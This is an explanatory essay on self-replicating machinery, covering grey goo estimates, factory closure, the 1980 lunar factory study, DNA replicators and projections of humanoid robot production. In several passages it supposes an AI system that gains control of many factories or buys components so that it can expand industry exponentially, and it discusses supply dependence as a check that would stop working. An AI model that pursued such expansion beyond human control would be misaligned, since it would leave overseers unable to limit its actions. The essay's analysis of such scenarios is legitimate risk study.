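The argument about reactions is still open, and only experiments can settle it. Some favour Drexler. In 1999 Wilson Ho and Hyojune Lee used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope, an instrument that can image and move single atoms, to carry a carbon monoxide molecule to an iron atom and bond the two. They did this at about 13 degrees above absolute zero, one molecule at a time. An assembler would need many different reactions of this kind, each reliable enough to repeat billions of times. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* quotes Drexler's own warning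 that assemblers "will not be able to build everything that could exist".

### Grey goo

In 1986, Drexler described a catastrophe that begins with a tiny replicator that can live outdoors. Such a machine could feed on plants and animals, spread like pollen and, in his words, "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days." This became known as the grey goo problem. Freitas prefers the term "global ecophagy", the eating of the environment, and in his 2000 paper he tried to calculate how fast it could happen.

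Replicators of this kind would eat living things because biomass supplies both carbon and energy. Ordinary rock holds little carbon, and its natural radioactivity supplies less than a millionth of a watt per cubic metre. Freitas estimates that the smallest replicator able to digest all kinds of living matter would have about 70 million atoms and might copy itself in 100 seconds. Carbon makes up about 23% of the weight of living things, so he assumes that at most 23% of the world's biomass could become machines. If nothing slowed the replicators down, one machine could multiply to that total in about 7,600 seconds, or just over two hours. This assumes that each new part starts work before the rest of its machine is finished. If machines start copying only once they are complete, the 109 doublings needed would take about three hours.

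Real replicators would also have to travel. A wind of ten metres a second would take about a month to spread them across the Earth from a single starting point, but only 40 minutes from a million evenly spaced ones. An accidental leak from one laboratory would therefore spread far more slowly than a planned attack. Scarce materials could also slow copying. The designs Freitas examined contain up to 40 times as much sulphur by weight as living tissue, and waiting for sulphur could slow copying by about the same factor.

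Heat sets a tighter limit. Freitas assumes that building a kilogram of machinery releases about 100 megajoules, roughly the energy in two or three kilograms of petrol. If all the replicators worked at full speed, the heat would destroy their food supply. Even if they heated the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water, the last doubling alone would take about twelve days. If they limited the warming to 4°C, he calculates that they would need about 20 months.

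These numbers are rough. The 20 months covers only the final doubling, and by Freitas's rule the whole heat-limited phase lasts about twice as long. But he also overstates the heat several times over, because he counts 100 megajoules for every kilogram of biomass when less than a quarter of it can become machinery. The likely range is months to a few years. A more efficient chemistry that released only 0.1 megajoules per kilogram would cut the last doubling to about 1,000 seconds, but Freitas knew of no design that could achieve it.

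He concludes that vigilant monitoring would detect the replicators early enough to stop them, but that depends on what counts as early. In one of his examples, the replicators copy themselves at full speed until waste heat has raised the Earth's average temperature to 27°C. At that point they weigh 50 million tonnes in total, only 0.001% of all biomass. If someone had released them in enough places, they could reach that weight in about two hours. He allows seven months for the remaining growth, but the replicators would already be everywhere when those months began.

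Freitas thinks replicators able to consume the whole biosphere are very unlikely to arise by accident, because they would have to break down wood, skin, leaves and thousands of other materials. He considers simpler machines that consume one uniform, energy-rich material a greater near-term risk. His main example is machines that consume the asphalt and rubber in the world's roads and tyres, and that vehicles would spread from place to place. In *The future of nanotechnology* (Physics World), Jones judges that visions of machines consuming the Earth are probably wrong.

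### Factories that cannot live outdoors

Drexler later moved away from the free-living replicator. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix argued that fast molecular manufacturing does not need one. A desktop factory could be bolted to a table and run on purified chemicals. It could not move about, use natural materials or evolve. A machine that could survive outdoors would need extra equipment for finding and breaking down natural materials, which would make it harder to design and worse at manufacturing. They wanted governments to ban anything like it.

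This is a good answer to the fear of an accident, because a desktop factory that needs purified chemicals would stop when they ran out. It is a weaker answer to deliberate misuse. Phoenix and Drexler accepted that someone could build a free-living replicator, though it would be very difficult and there would be little reason to do it. They worried more that the new factories would be used to make ordinary weapons, which would be easier to make than replicators and more attractive to governments. Factories that can make other factories can still double in number, so a country or an AI system with ample supplies could expand production very quickly without releasing any replicators into the wild.

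### What laboratories can build

In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council considered molecular manufacturing in *A Matter of Size*, its review of the federal nanotechnology programme. It found that scientists could make theoretical calculations, but could not reliably predict the speeds, error rates, energy efficiency or range of reactions such systems might eventually achieve. The committee did not call the idea impossible, and it recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations and link them to the theory.

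The gap between calculation and experiment comes partly from Drexler's method. In *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing*, Drexler (2013) explains that he chose stiff structures with strong bonds because computers can model them with confidence, but admits that they will be among the hardest to make. Chemists can more easily make floppy molecules that fold up by themselves, but those are harder to predict. His analysis can therefore make a factory look physically plausible while giving little guidance on how to build the first one. The economist Robin Hanson makes a related point in *My Critique Of Drexler*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. He argues that physical laws may permit a technology, but that we can learn little from them about how soon people will have it. Supporters of diamond-like machinery at the Nanofactory Collaboration have kept a list of unsolved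 technical problems since 2001, which they call lengthy but almost certainly incomplete.

Nobody has built an assembler. Physicists can place single atoms where they want them, and the results are useful. *An 11-Qubit Atom Processor in Silicon* (2025) describes a small quantum computer that works with a handful of phosphorus atoms, which its makers positioned using a scanning tunnelling microscope. But that microscope is a large laboratory instrument that doesn't make copies of itself.

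Work with biological materials has progressed further. In 1981 Drexler proposed protein design as the first step towards machinery that could position reactive molecules. Protein design has since become an established science, and David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. So far, though, living cells manufacture the designed proteins.

The nearest thing to a self-copying molecular machine is made of DNA. In *Exponential Growth and Selection in Self-Replicating Materials from DNA Origami Rafts* (2017), He, Sha and colleagues folded DNA strands into flat tiles, or rafts, and joined some of them into a starting pattern. Loose rafts in the liquid stuck to matching rafts in the pattern and lined up beside one another. Ultraviolet light bonded these neighbours, and heat then separated the new pattern from the old one, so both could serve as templates in the next cycle. The number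 of patterns roughly doubled with each cycle and passed seven million after 24 cycles.

*Toward Three-Dimensional DNA Industrial Nanorobots* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2023) describes a device about 100 nanometres across that picks up DNA parts, folds to bring them into position, holds them while ultraviolet light joins them, and releases the product. It can build a three-dimensional object or another working device like itself. This comes closer to von Neumann's machine than copying a flat pattern does, because the copy can do a job.

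Both DNA systems copy themselves, and the copies can copy again, but neither system makes its own parts. People manufacture the DNA strands, fold them into components, add them to the liquid and switch the lamp and heater on and off. If the supply of folded DNA runs out, or someone turns off the lamp, the copying stops. In Jones, Haufe and colleagues' terms, the devices are assisted replicators, and they are very heavily assisted. The light-powered microrobots and living-cell robots that other groups have made don't manufacture their own parts from simple chemicals either.

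## How much of itself a factory can make

Larger machines depend on outside supplies just as the DNA devices do. Nobody has built a factory that copies itself from raw materials. In *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System*, Shubov (2021) wants to fill the solar system with replicating industry, but he concedes that a fully self-replicating factory may need technology that takes centuries to develop. Freitas and Merkle recount a more optimistic forecast from 1995, when Raj Reddy, who headed the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, listed "95% self-replicating systems" among the challenges within technological reach by 2015.

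Sceptics also point out that the firms that make a robot's motors and chips buy their own machinery from specialised firms all over the world, and that building a second robot factory doesn't create a second chip plant. Davidson and Hadshar's formula for the doubling time leaves out this difficulty because they assume that factories can turn all their output into whatever new equipment they need.

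### What a factory would have to supply

For full closure, a factory has to make all of its own components and every tool needed to make them. *Are self replicating machines feasible* calls near-total closure the most critical issue for self-replication.

Freitas and Merkle begin with parts closure, which means that a factory can make every part of every machine in it, down to the last screw and spring. The factory also needs matter closure, the ability to process materials in all the ways its construction requires. Energy closure means that it generates enough power, in the right forms, to do the work. Information closure means that it can control the work without outside direction. A factory with all of these would still take in rock and sunlight, but it would collect them from its surroundings without help.

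Freitas and Merkle think computer viruses already prove that information closure is possible, since viruses spread with nobody directing them. But a virus is weak evidence that a steelworks could run itself, because the controller there has to notice a cracked furnace lining and organise the repair. Capable AI could help most directly with control. It could help with a missing bearing only by designing or running a machine that makes bearings.

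The 1980 lunar study group, whose work Freitas and Gilbreath edited, also distinguished between making a part at all, making enough of it and making it fast enough. A factory that needs 1,000 bearings for its copy but can make only 900 is short of bearings, even though it can produce them. If it can make all 1,000 but takes ten years, the copy takes at least ten years, however quickly the other parts are ready.

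Adding a machine to make a missing part usually creates a need for other things the factory can't make. Suppose a factory cannot make bearings, so its designers add a grinding machine. The grinder needs abrasive wheels, a fast motor and bearings of its own. The wheels need a kiln, and the kiln needs heat-resistant bricks and a temperature sensor. If each added machine requires, on average, half a further machine that the factory doesn't have, ten added machines lead to only about ten more in total. If each requires more than one, the number of machines keeps growing until the new ones begin to share parts and tools with the old ones.

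The study group proposed to handle this by repetition. Designers list what the factory can't make, add machines that can make those things, and check the enlarged factory again. Once nothing is missing, they remove whatever the factory can do without. Freitas and Merkle compare the task to writing a sentence that correctly counts its own letters, because correcting one number changes the letters and so makes other numbers wrong.

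Designers can also limit the list of materials from the start. *Vertical Closure Constraint for Self-replicating Machines* (2024) describes a lunar machine designed around a list of materials available on the Moon, with 3D printers making the major components. Fewer materials mean fewer refineries and fewer kinds of tool. But the machine is cruder, because engineers have to use materials from the list even when others would work better.

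### The import bill

A factory without full closure can still grow if somebody sends it the missing parts. The amount they have to send is simple to calculate:

imports = (1 − closure) × mass added

At 96% closure by mass, every 100 tonnes of new factory contain 4 tonnes of imported parts. Growing from 100 to 100,000 tonnes therefore requires about 4,000 tonnes of imports.

| Closure by mass | Tonnes of factory per tonne imported | Imports needed to grow from 100 to 100,000 tonnes |
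|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 50,000 tonnes |
| 67% | 3 | 33,000 tonnes |
| 90% | 10 | 10,000 tonnes |
| 96% | 25 | 4,000 tonnes |
| 99% | 100 | 1,000 tonnes |

The timing of the imports matters as much as the total. A 100-tonne factory that doubles every year at 96% closure needs 4 tonnes of imports in its first year, 8 in its second and 16 in its third. If imports can keep doubling too, the factory reaches 100,000 tonnes in about ten years.

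Now suppose the suppliers can send only 40 tonnes a year. The factory doubles each year for four years and reaches 1,600 tonnes, but a fifth doubling would need 64 tonnes from the suppliers. From then on it can add only 25 times the annual shipment, or 1,000 tonnes a year. Growth is then linear, and the remaining 98,400 tonnes take another 98 years.

Even that assumes nothing wears out. If a tenth of the factory wears out each year and it can't reuse the imported parts, a 10,000-tonne factory needs all 40 tonnes for replacements. It stops growing at that size and never reaches 100,000 tonnes.

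The 96% in this example is the top of a range that Freitas and Merkle report from early studies of manufacturing in space. Those studies concluded that particular factories, which did not copy themselves, could reach 90 to 96% closure. L5 News' *Off Planet Industry* describes a factory of this general kind, which would have built one solar power satellite a year, weighing about 100,000 tons, mostly from lunar raw material. Making solar panels and girders out of lunar material is easier than making the machines that make them, so 96% is an optimistic figure for a self-replicating factory.

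Measuring closure by mass can also make a factory seem more self-sufficient than it is, because the hardest parts to make are often light. The engineer George Friedman, whom Freitas and Merkle quote, pointed out that it takes many tons of equipment to make a few ounces of microchips. Freitas and Merkle put the ratio at about 35,000 to one. If such equipment made a chip every minute, it would produce its own weight in chips in 24 days, but chips make up very little of the equipment. A factory that imports its chips doesn't have to copy the equipment that makes them. Friedman therefore expected microelectronics to top everybody's list of vitamin parts.

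The last 4% may be far harder to make than the first 96%. Project Dyson, a website that gives no author for its notes, lists manufacturing equipment that would be difficult to replicate, including the extreme-ultraviolet light sources that print the finest chips, high-vacuum chambers and precision optics. A factory that added all of these to avoid importing a few tonnes of parts could become many times larger, and it would have to copy the additions as well.

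### The lunar factory of 1980

NASA's interest in replication began in 1979, when a workshop considered how to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, starting with 100 tons of machinery. Freitas and Merkle report that an ordinary plant of that size would have taken 6,000 years, while a replicating one would have needed less than 20. The two estimates are consistent. A plant that makes a million tons in 6,000 years makes about 167 tons a year. If the number of plants doubled every year, there would be 8,192 after thirteen years, and together they could make the whole million tons in about nine months.

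The following summer the study group worked out what such a plant would contain. In the version Freitas describes, the 100-ton seed is a circular site that grows outwards. Mining robots dig a ring-shaped pit around it and carry the soil to a chemical plant, which extracts the useful elements. The robots then dump the waste on the inner side of the pit, and five paving robots use focused sunlight to melt the surface into basalt slabs. The factory expands over the slabs until it reaches a size its designers chose in advance. Inside, one section turns the extracted elements into parts and another assembles the parts into machines.

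An appendix, *LMF* (Lunar Manufacturing Facility) *Parts Fabrication Sector*, gives the most detail on closure. It assumes that an average part weighs 100 grams, so the seed contains about a million parts, and the factory has one year to copy them all. The weight is a cautious estimate, since the average part of a car weighs about half a kilogram.

Industry uses perhaps 300 distinct manufacturing processes, but the group thought four would be enough for the seed. A casting robot makes plaster moulds and fills them with molten metal. A laser cuts, welds and polishes the castings. Another machine deposits metal vapour as thin sheets, and an extruder spins basalt into insulating fibre. The casting robot works from a library of about a thousand sample parts, which together weigh only 100 kilograms. To finish a million parts in a year, it has to prepare a batch of 100 moulds every 52 minutes,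 or about one every 30 seconds. The group considered this feasible because most parts would have simple shapes.

The group did not prove that these machines could make every part of the seed. A proof would have required listing every part and showing that the factory could produce enough of each within the year, which they estimated would take tens of thousands of hours of work even for a very simple system. The appendix instead lists the kinds of part found in ordinary machines, such as bolts, shafts, springs, pipes and hoses, as a test for the four processes. If the processes can make everything on the list, parts closure is plausible.

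This argument covers only the parts that are easy to make. The list includes no lasers, lenses or chips, even though one of the four processes depends on a laser. The appendix leaves chip production to other work and allows 7 tons of equipment for it, a figure from a personal communication. The group showed that a lunar factory could probably make most of its own weight, since most of that weight would be simple metal parts, but not that it could make every kind of part it needs.

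They did propose a way to find out, in stages that would each start closer to raw materials. In the first stage, a computer with robot arms would assemble another computer and another set of arms from large ready-made pieces, such as circuit cards and whole joints. In the second, the arms would start from individual chips, motors, bearings and gears. In the third, the arms would build the machines that make those components, such as a gear-cutting machine.

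NASA's head, Robert Frosch, was enthusiastic. He had said in 1979 that the technology was already available and that development might take a decade. Frosch left when the administration changed in 1981, and NASA never funded the plan.

### A probe that copies two-thirds of itself

In *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, Borgue and Hein (2020) asked how much of itself a small spacecraft could copy with technology that exists or soon will. Their proposed probe weighs about 70 kilograms. It would land on asteroids, scoop up metal powder, mix it with an organic binder and print the mixture into parts for a robot arm to assemble. It could copy 47 kilograms of its parts, or 67% of the total, which Borgue and Hein round to 70%. The other 23 kilograms would have to come from Earth.

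The probe makes some parts and carries others, divided along the same lines as in the lunar study. It makes its own frames, brackets, antennas and mechanical parts. It carries spare computers, sensors, radios, solar cells, lasers and power cables for its descendants, and the copying stops when these spares run out.

Borgue and Hein believe that a probe could in theory make every one of these things. But printers for solar cells and electronics weigh more than 100 kilograms, so the probe would have to copy a printer heavier than itself. For metal parts, a laser printer gives strong, durable results but weighs over 100 kilograms and uses a kilowatt of power, so they chose a cruder printer that weighs 5 kilograms and uses 50 watts. A more capable printer can make more of the probe's parts, but it also adds parts that the probe has to make.

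Each copy saves only about 2 kilograms of launch weight, because its spares weigh 23 kilograms and an ordinary probe that did the same exploring, without the mining and printing equipment, would weigh about 25 kilograms. Borgue and Hein expect their design to reduce total launch weight on missions that need more than about a dozen probes. That fits their rounded figure of 70%, which leaves 21 kilograms of spares per copy. With the 23 kilograms in their breakdown, the break-even point rises to about two dozen probes. These comparisons cover only launch weight and leave out the cost of developing the probe.

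They also blamed the AI of 2020, which they thought could not manage a large mining and manufacturing operation far from Earth. That part of their case has weakened as AI has improved. Better AI could run a larger factory with less help, but the solar-cell printer would still weigh more than the probe.

The RepRap, a desktop 3D printer, follows the same pattern. Project Dyson estimates that it can make about 50% of itself, all of it structural parts, though this is a rough figure from a weak source.

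RepRap nevertheless spread quickly, from a single printer to about 4,500 in two and a half years. That is about twelve doublings, or one every eleven weeks. Users had to buy the motors, but supply did not limit growth, because a few thousand printers need only a tiny share of the world's motors. A partly closed machine can therefore multiply fast while it is rare. Imported parts begin to limit it only when demand for them becomes large compared with what the rest of industry can supply.

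### How much the supplied parts already contain

The percentage of closure depends on where the counting starts. Freitas and Gilbreath give an extreme case, in which a robot "reproduces" by inserting a fuse into an otherwise complete robot. Measured by the number of working robots, this is self-replication, even though somebody else did almost all of the work of building the second robot.

Chirikjian (2022), in *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication*, proposes a measure that exposes the trick:

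degree of self-replication = complexity of the whole system ÷ complexity of a supplied part

If the supplied parts differ, Chirikjian recommends using the most complex one. If complexity means the number of separate pieces, a robot of 2,000 pieces that assembles its copy from ten 200-piece modules scores 10, and it would score 2,000 if it started from the individual pieces. The robot with the fuse scores about 1, because the other robot is supplied almost complete. Chirikjian suggests that a bacterium might score in the millions, while the physical replicators built so far score in the tens or hundreds. Supplying even one microprocessor keeps the score low, because that single part is so complex.

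The score also depends on how one measures complexity. Engineers could count pieces, add up the energy needed to make them, or use the length of the computer program that controls their production. Chirikjian accepts all three without choosing one. The score is useful for comparing two designs measured the same way, but it can't be used to determine how far a particular machine is from full self-replication.

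His other measure is entropy, which describes how disordered the parts are when the machine receives them. A robot that takes parts from fixed places in a tray has an easier job than one that has to find them in a heap. The entropy of a set of possible arrangements is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each arrangement and H is in bits. When all the arrangements are equally likely, H is simply the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to identify the right one.

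If a loose bolt can lie in any of 1,024 places and point in any of eight directions, it has 8,192 possible arrangements, so its entropy is 13 bits. A thousand such bolts, each placed independently, have 13,000 bits of entropy. If someone has already sorted the bolts into a tray, with each in a known place and all pointing the same way, their entropy is zero.

Designers can also shape the parts to make the job easier. If a square plate looks the same after each quarter turn, the robot has fewer ways to insert it wrongly. If that symmetry reduces the eight possible directions to two that matter, the entropy of a loose plate falls from 13 bits to 11. Fences and containers also help by limiting where a part can be.

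Lunar soil is disordered in a different way, because its elements are mixed together and locked in minerals. Knowing the position of every grain would not separate the aluminium from the oxygen. Chirikjian says that measuring this mixing requires other kinds of entropy, closer to those in thermodynamics. Laboratory robots that build copies of themselves avoid the problem by starting with finished modules, often in known positions. They show that a machine can do the last steps of copying itself, but the steps with the most disorder and the most complex parts happen earlier, in ordinary mines and factories.

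### Robots that help to build robots

Commercial robot factories begin at the same late stage. Fanuc, a Japanese maker of robots and machine tools, opened a $38 million plant in January 1981 where robots made other robots. It ran unattended for one or two shifts out of three. Freitas and Merkle report that it failed economically and closed, and that Fanuc opened a successor in 1998, where a two-armed robot with a vision sensor and six force sensors assembles smaller robots. They call these robots effectively self-replicating, "given parts", but making the parts is most of the work.

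The newest example is a plant in Liuzhou, in southern China, where UBTECH, a Chinese maker of humanoid robots, started production on 12 September 2026. Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) gives the plant's capacity as 10,000 robots a year, at a rate of one every ten minutes. UBTECH calls its method "robots building robots".

The robots mostly move things. 曹 (2026), in *Weltweit erste intelligente Fabrik für humanoide Roboter nimmt die Produktion auf*, reports that UBTECH's Cruzr robots load and unload pallets, carry materials and feed them to the line. For final assembly, the plant uses robot arms that work beside people, power-assisted lifting equipment, driverless vehicles and turntables. A central computer system that UBTECH and Siemens developed together schedules orders, distributes materials and monitors quality.

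Sözcü's *İnsansı robotlar kendi fabrikalarını kurdu* explains that human workers and specialised automation still do much of the precision work, and that no humanoid assembles another from start to finish. Each robot contains more than 2,000 screws of various types. Robot arms help workers tighten them, according to Kiến Thức's *UBTECH mở nhà máy, cứ 10 phút ra một robot hình người*. At one robot every ten minutes, the factory tightens more than three screws a second.

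Sözcü also points out that both output figures are design targets, which the plant would reach only at full capacity. The two targets are nearly equivalent, since making 10,000 robots at ten minutes each would take 1,667 hours, or about 208 eight-hour shifts, which is one shift a day for most of the working year. A line that produced a robot every ten minutes, day and night, would make more than 52,000 a year. Kiến Thức notes that the plant's actual output will depend on demand.

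The line can finish a robot every ten minutes because it works on many at once, but each robot takes much longer than that to make. Tests on each finished robot take more than four hours, so at full speed the plant would have at least 24 robots under test at any moment. The ten-minute rate also excludes the time suppliers spend on the parts.

Those suppliers make the components that matter most for closure. According to Sözcü, China's large manufacturing network provides batteries, motors, gearboxes, bearings, electronics and sensors. UBTECH vice-president Pang Jianxin has said that mass production is inseparable from China's supply chain, according to Antena 3's *„Roboți care construiesc roboți”. Cum arată prima fabrică AI de roboți umanoizi*. The plant makes robots, a few of which work there, but it doesn't make their chips or the machine tools that cut their gears.

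By the standard of the three-stage plan of 1980, Liuzhou has not finished the first stage, because people still help to assemble ready-made components. Fanuc's first plant made fixed arms for factory work, but a humanoid or wheeled robot that can carry, load and sort could in principle do many of the jobs in the plants that supply its parts. If UBTECH's robots moved into motor and bearing factories, they would begin to take over more of the work of making robots, without the whole supply chain having to move into one factory.

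### Sharing the work and buying the rest

The main reply to the sceptics is that no single factory needs full closure. Friedman observed that the factories of the United States, taken together, must be able to produce more factories, since the existing ones had to come from somewhere. Ford once came close to making cars entirely from its own materials and parts. Freitas and Merkle describe its River Rouge complex near Detroit, which made its own iron, steel, glass, tyres and engines, using ore and coal from Ford's mines and rubber from its plantations in Brazil. However, the complex produced cars and tractors rather than copies of itself.

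Friedman's argument proves that a large enough group of factories can achieve full closure of materials and energy. With today's supply chains, that group would have to extend well beyond one country. The factories in his example also depend on people. Freitas and Merkle answer that an economy that makes all of its own structure counts as self-replicating, whether people or computers control it. That definition is reasonable, but the catastrophic scenario depends on whether the factories can run without people, since an industry that needs millions of workers can copy itself and still stop when they stop working.

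If robots could do the workers' jobs, the world's existing factories would already form a closed system, and nobody would have to fit mining, refining and chip-making into a 100-ton seed. Davidson and Hadshar have this version in mind, and the lunar studies are a poor objection to it. But the seed would then be most of world industry, so an AI system would need control over a great many plants, or the cooperation of their owners, before it could grow this way.

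The other reply is that a robot industry could buy its vitamin parts. The lunar designers tried hard to avoid imports because every kilogram had to travel by rocket, but on Earth a lorry can deliver the chips. An AI system that ran a manufacturing business could order components from the same suppliers as UBTECH and pay for them by selling some of what it made. Even in space, Shubov's own proposed "guided" factory would make simple machines, import the most complicated ones from Earth and rely on people to run it.

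Stockpiling would also help. At 96% closure, the 4,000 tonnes of imports needed for thousandfold growth would fit on one small cargo ship. An industry that had bought them in advance could complete all ten doublings after its suppliers cut it off. But it would have to choose the right parts years ahead, and those parts would be useless for any better design it later developed.

Without such a stockpile, purchases must double each time the industry does. Early purchases can go unnoticed among ordinary orders, but those in the tenth doubling are 512 times as large as those in the first. By then, the world's capacity to make components could limit growth, and sellers and governments would have had several doublings to notice and refuse. Chirikjian recommends deliberately keeping this kind of dependence, because a replicator that needs supplied computers or lasers is safer than one that could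 continue without them. The protection works only while the supplier stays outside the replicating system, so it would end if robots ran the chip plants too, because the system would then make its own vitamin parts.

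## How fast robot production could grow

A robot industry that buys its parts can grow only as fast as its suppliers and builders allow. Denain and Rivière (2026) try to estimate that speed in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. They suppose that robots suddenly become good enough for most manual work, so that demand is almost unlimited and money is not a constraint, and ask how long production would take to catch up. They look first at past surges in production, then at the factories and parts that a new surge would need.

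They assume throughout that ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers run everything. They mostly leave out robots that build robots, because these would make a large difference only once many capable robots were already at work.

### Growth today and in wartime

Denain and Rivière estimate how many robots of each type the world made in 2025, and how fast production has been doubling.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
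|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 42 months |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months |

If these trends continued, there would be about 75 million humanoids in the world by 2031. Denain and Rivière don't trust that number, because going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. Most buyers have also wanted humanoids for research or publicity, so their purchases are weak evidence of how many an employer would buy to do a job. Denain and Rivière have more confidence in the trend for quadrupeds, which firms buy for inspection and security.

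Humanoid sales in 2026 have stayed close to the fast pace. The market-research firm Counterpoint also counted 16,000 humanoids for 2025. Its *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts first-half shipments at over 22,000, almost four times as many as a year earlier. The third quarter brings the 2026 total to more than 38,000, according to ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026).

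These counts are rough. For the same half-year, WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) cites a count of 19,100 from the research firm Smart Analytics Global. World Journal's *中國人形機器人上半年出貨逾1.9萬台 占全球78%* (2026) reports one count of nearly 25,000 and another of 36,000.

Doubt about the buyers also remains. According to Counterpoint, 13% of the robots went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics. ITHome reports that most of the recent growth came from places like theme parks and shops, and that factory and warehouse projects were still trials. Smart Analytics Global says that over 70% went to "industrial and commercial" uses, but that category might include robots that greet customers.

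To see how urgent demand affects production growth, Denain and Rivière compare how much production multiplied each year before and after a sudden shock. The last column below divides the yearly multiple after the shock by the one before it.

| Case | Before, per year | After, per year | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | ×1.25 | ×2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | ×2.57 | ×4.47 | 1.7 |
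| Soviet tanks, Second World War | ×1.32 | ×1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | ×1.0 | ×4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, Ukraine war | ×1.11 | ×1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | ×1.0 | ×1.7 | 1.7 |

One estimate, based on the cases judged most comparable, is a speed-up of 1.4 to 2.2. Quadruped production now multiplies by about 2.3 a year. With the speed-up, it would multiply by 3.2 to 5.1 a year, doubling every five to seven months (the original estimate gives five to eight). Production of arms, drones and wheeled robots would double every 10 to 16 months.

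The choice of range matters, because the drones fall below it and the rubber above it. It's also unclear whether wartime is a generous comparison. Governments could order car plants to make tanks but might not do the same for robots. On the other hand, a robot that can do most manual jobs could have a far larger market than any of these products.

### Building the factories

Tesla's factory in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière think that with unlimited money China could build a factory in about six to nine months at best, while 10 to 12 months is usual there. In most Western countries a new factory takes two years or more. Converting an old one is quicker. Ford took eight to ten months to refit a three-million-square-foot plant in Louisville to make electric vehicles.

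One estimate of how much factory space humanoids need is based on RoboFab, robot maker Agility's plant in Oregon, which covers 70,000 square feet and has a target of 10,000 robots a year. The estimate assumes the plant will reach 60% of that target, or about 0.09 robots per square foot a year, which is close to the figure for cars in car factories. At that rate, making ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, or some 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

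The target warrants some caution. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* reported that Agility expected to ship only "hundreds" of robots in 2025 from a plant that could make more than 10,000.

Twenty such factories would need about 40,000 workers to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. Denain and Rivière base the range for running them on battery and car plants. RoboFab plans a staff of 500, and at that density the same floor space would need almost 800,000 people, but Denain and Rivière expect larger factories to need fewer people per square foot. Even 800,000 is small compared with the world's industrial workforce, so a shortage of assembly workers would probably not stop humanoid production from reaching ten million a year.

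### Reducers and other scarce parts

An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force, while a robot's knee has to turn slowly and lift a heavy leg. A reducer is a set of gears between the two that reduces the speed and increases the turning force. If a motor turns at 3,000 revolutions a minute and the reducer slows it a hundredfold, the joint turns at 30 revolutions a minute with nearly a hundred times the motor's turning force.

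A humanoid needs a reducer at each major joint, usually 20 to 40 in total. According to The Robot Report, the American robot maker Figure says its suppliers could provide three million joint actuators for 100,000 robots, or 30 each.

The humanoid in Denain and Rivière's calculation has six planetary reducers, for joints such as the thighs, and four cycloidal reducers, for joints such as the elbows. The world makes about three million planetary reducers and two million cycloidal reducers a year, which would be enough for 500,000 humanoids.

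That is about five doublings above the 16,000 made in 2025, since 16,000 × 2⁵ is 512,000. At the recent pace of one doubling every six months, production would reach the limit in two and a half years. In practice, it would happen sooner, because the calculation assumes that all the world's reducers go to humanoids, and other industries need them too. Quadrupeds, whose limit is 750,000 a year, use the same planetary reducers, so the two types of robot can't both reach their limits.

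Other parts would run short later. The table gives the number of humanoids that current world production of each part could supply.

| Part | Humanoids per year | Doublings above 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary or cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 5.0 |
| Strain wave reducers (for wrists and fingers) | 1,000,000 | 6.0 |
| Torque sensors, high-resolution encoders | 1,250,000 | 6.3 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 | 6.6 |
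| Ball screws, lead screws | 2,500,000 | 7.3 |
| Motion controllers | 3,750,000 | 7.9 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 | 8.1 |

At a six-month doubling time, production would pass from the first ceiling to the last in about 19 months. Solving the reducer shortage alone would therefore gain little time, and several industries would have to expand at once. Denain and Rivière suspect that some of the later ceilings are too low, because few manufacturers publish their output. Cameras, bearings, batteries and wiring are no obstacle. A million humanoids a year would use less than 0.1% of the cameras the world makes.

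Reducers are also much easier to make than computer chips, because their tolerances are in micrometres instead of nanometres and production doesn't need clean rooms. Chinese firms are already investing heavily and accepting lower profits than their Japanese rivals. Denain and Rivière expect output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 even without a surge in demand, and consider a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible if demand surges.

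Robots with more dexterous hands would need more parts. Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators in each hand, and hands like that could triple the number of reducers per robot. If all the extra reducers were strain wave reducers, today's supply would be enough for only about 210,000 humanoids. But warehouse work and light manufacturing may not require such hands, and better software has already let robots do precise work with simple grippers.

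### Projections for the end of 2030

In their main projection, Denain and Rivière assume that the surge in demand comes at the end of 2027, when the world is making 200,000 humanoids a year and the doubling time has lengthened to about nine months. The wartime comparisons alone would give 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They lower this estimate to allow for factories and reducers. Much of 2028 would go into building capacity, leaving about two years of production at full speed.

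They consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively and the factories open on time. More than 15 million would take unusual luck. Their central estimate for quadrupeds is 8 to 15 million. Drone production can grow sooner because it doesn't need purpose-built factories, and 100 to 200 million a year looks achievable.

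Market analysts, who don't assume such a surge, expect fewer humanoids. WAM reports a forecast of 500,000 a year by 2030, and World Journal reports one of more than 750,000.

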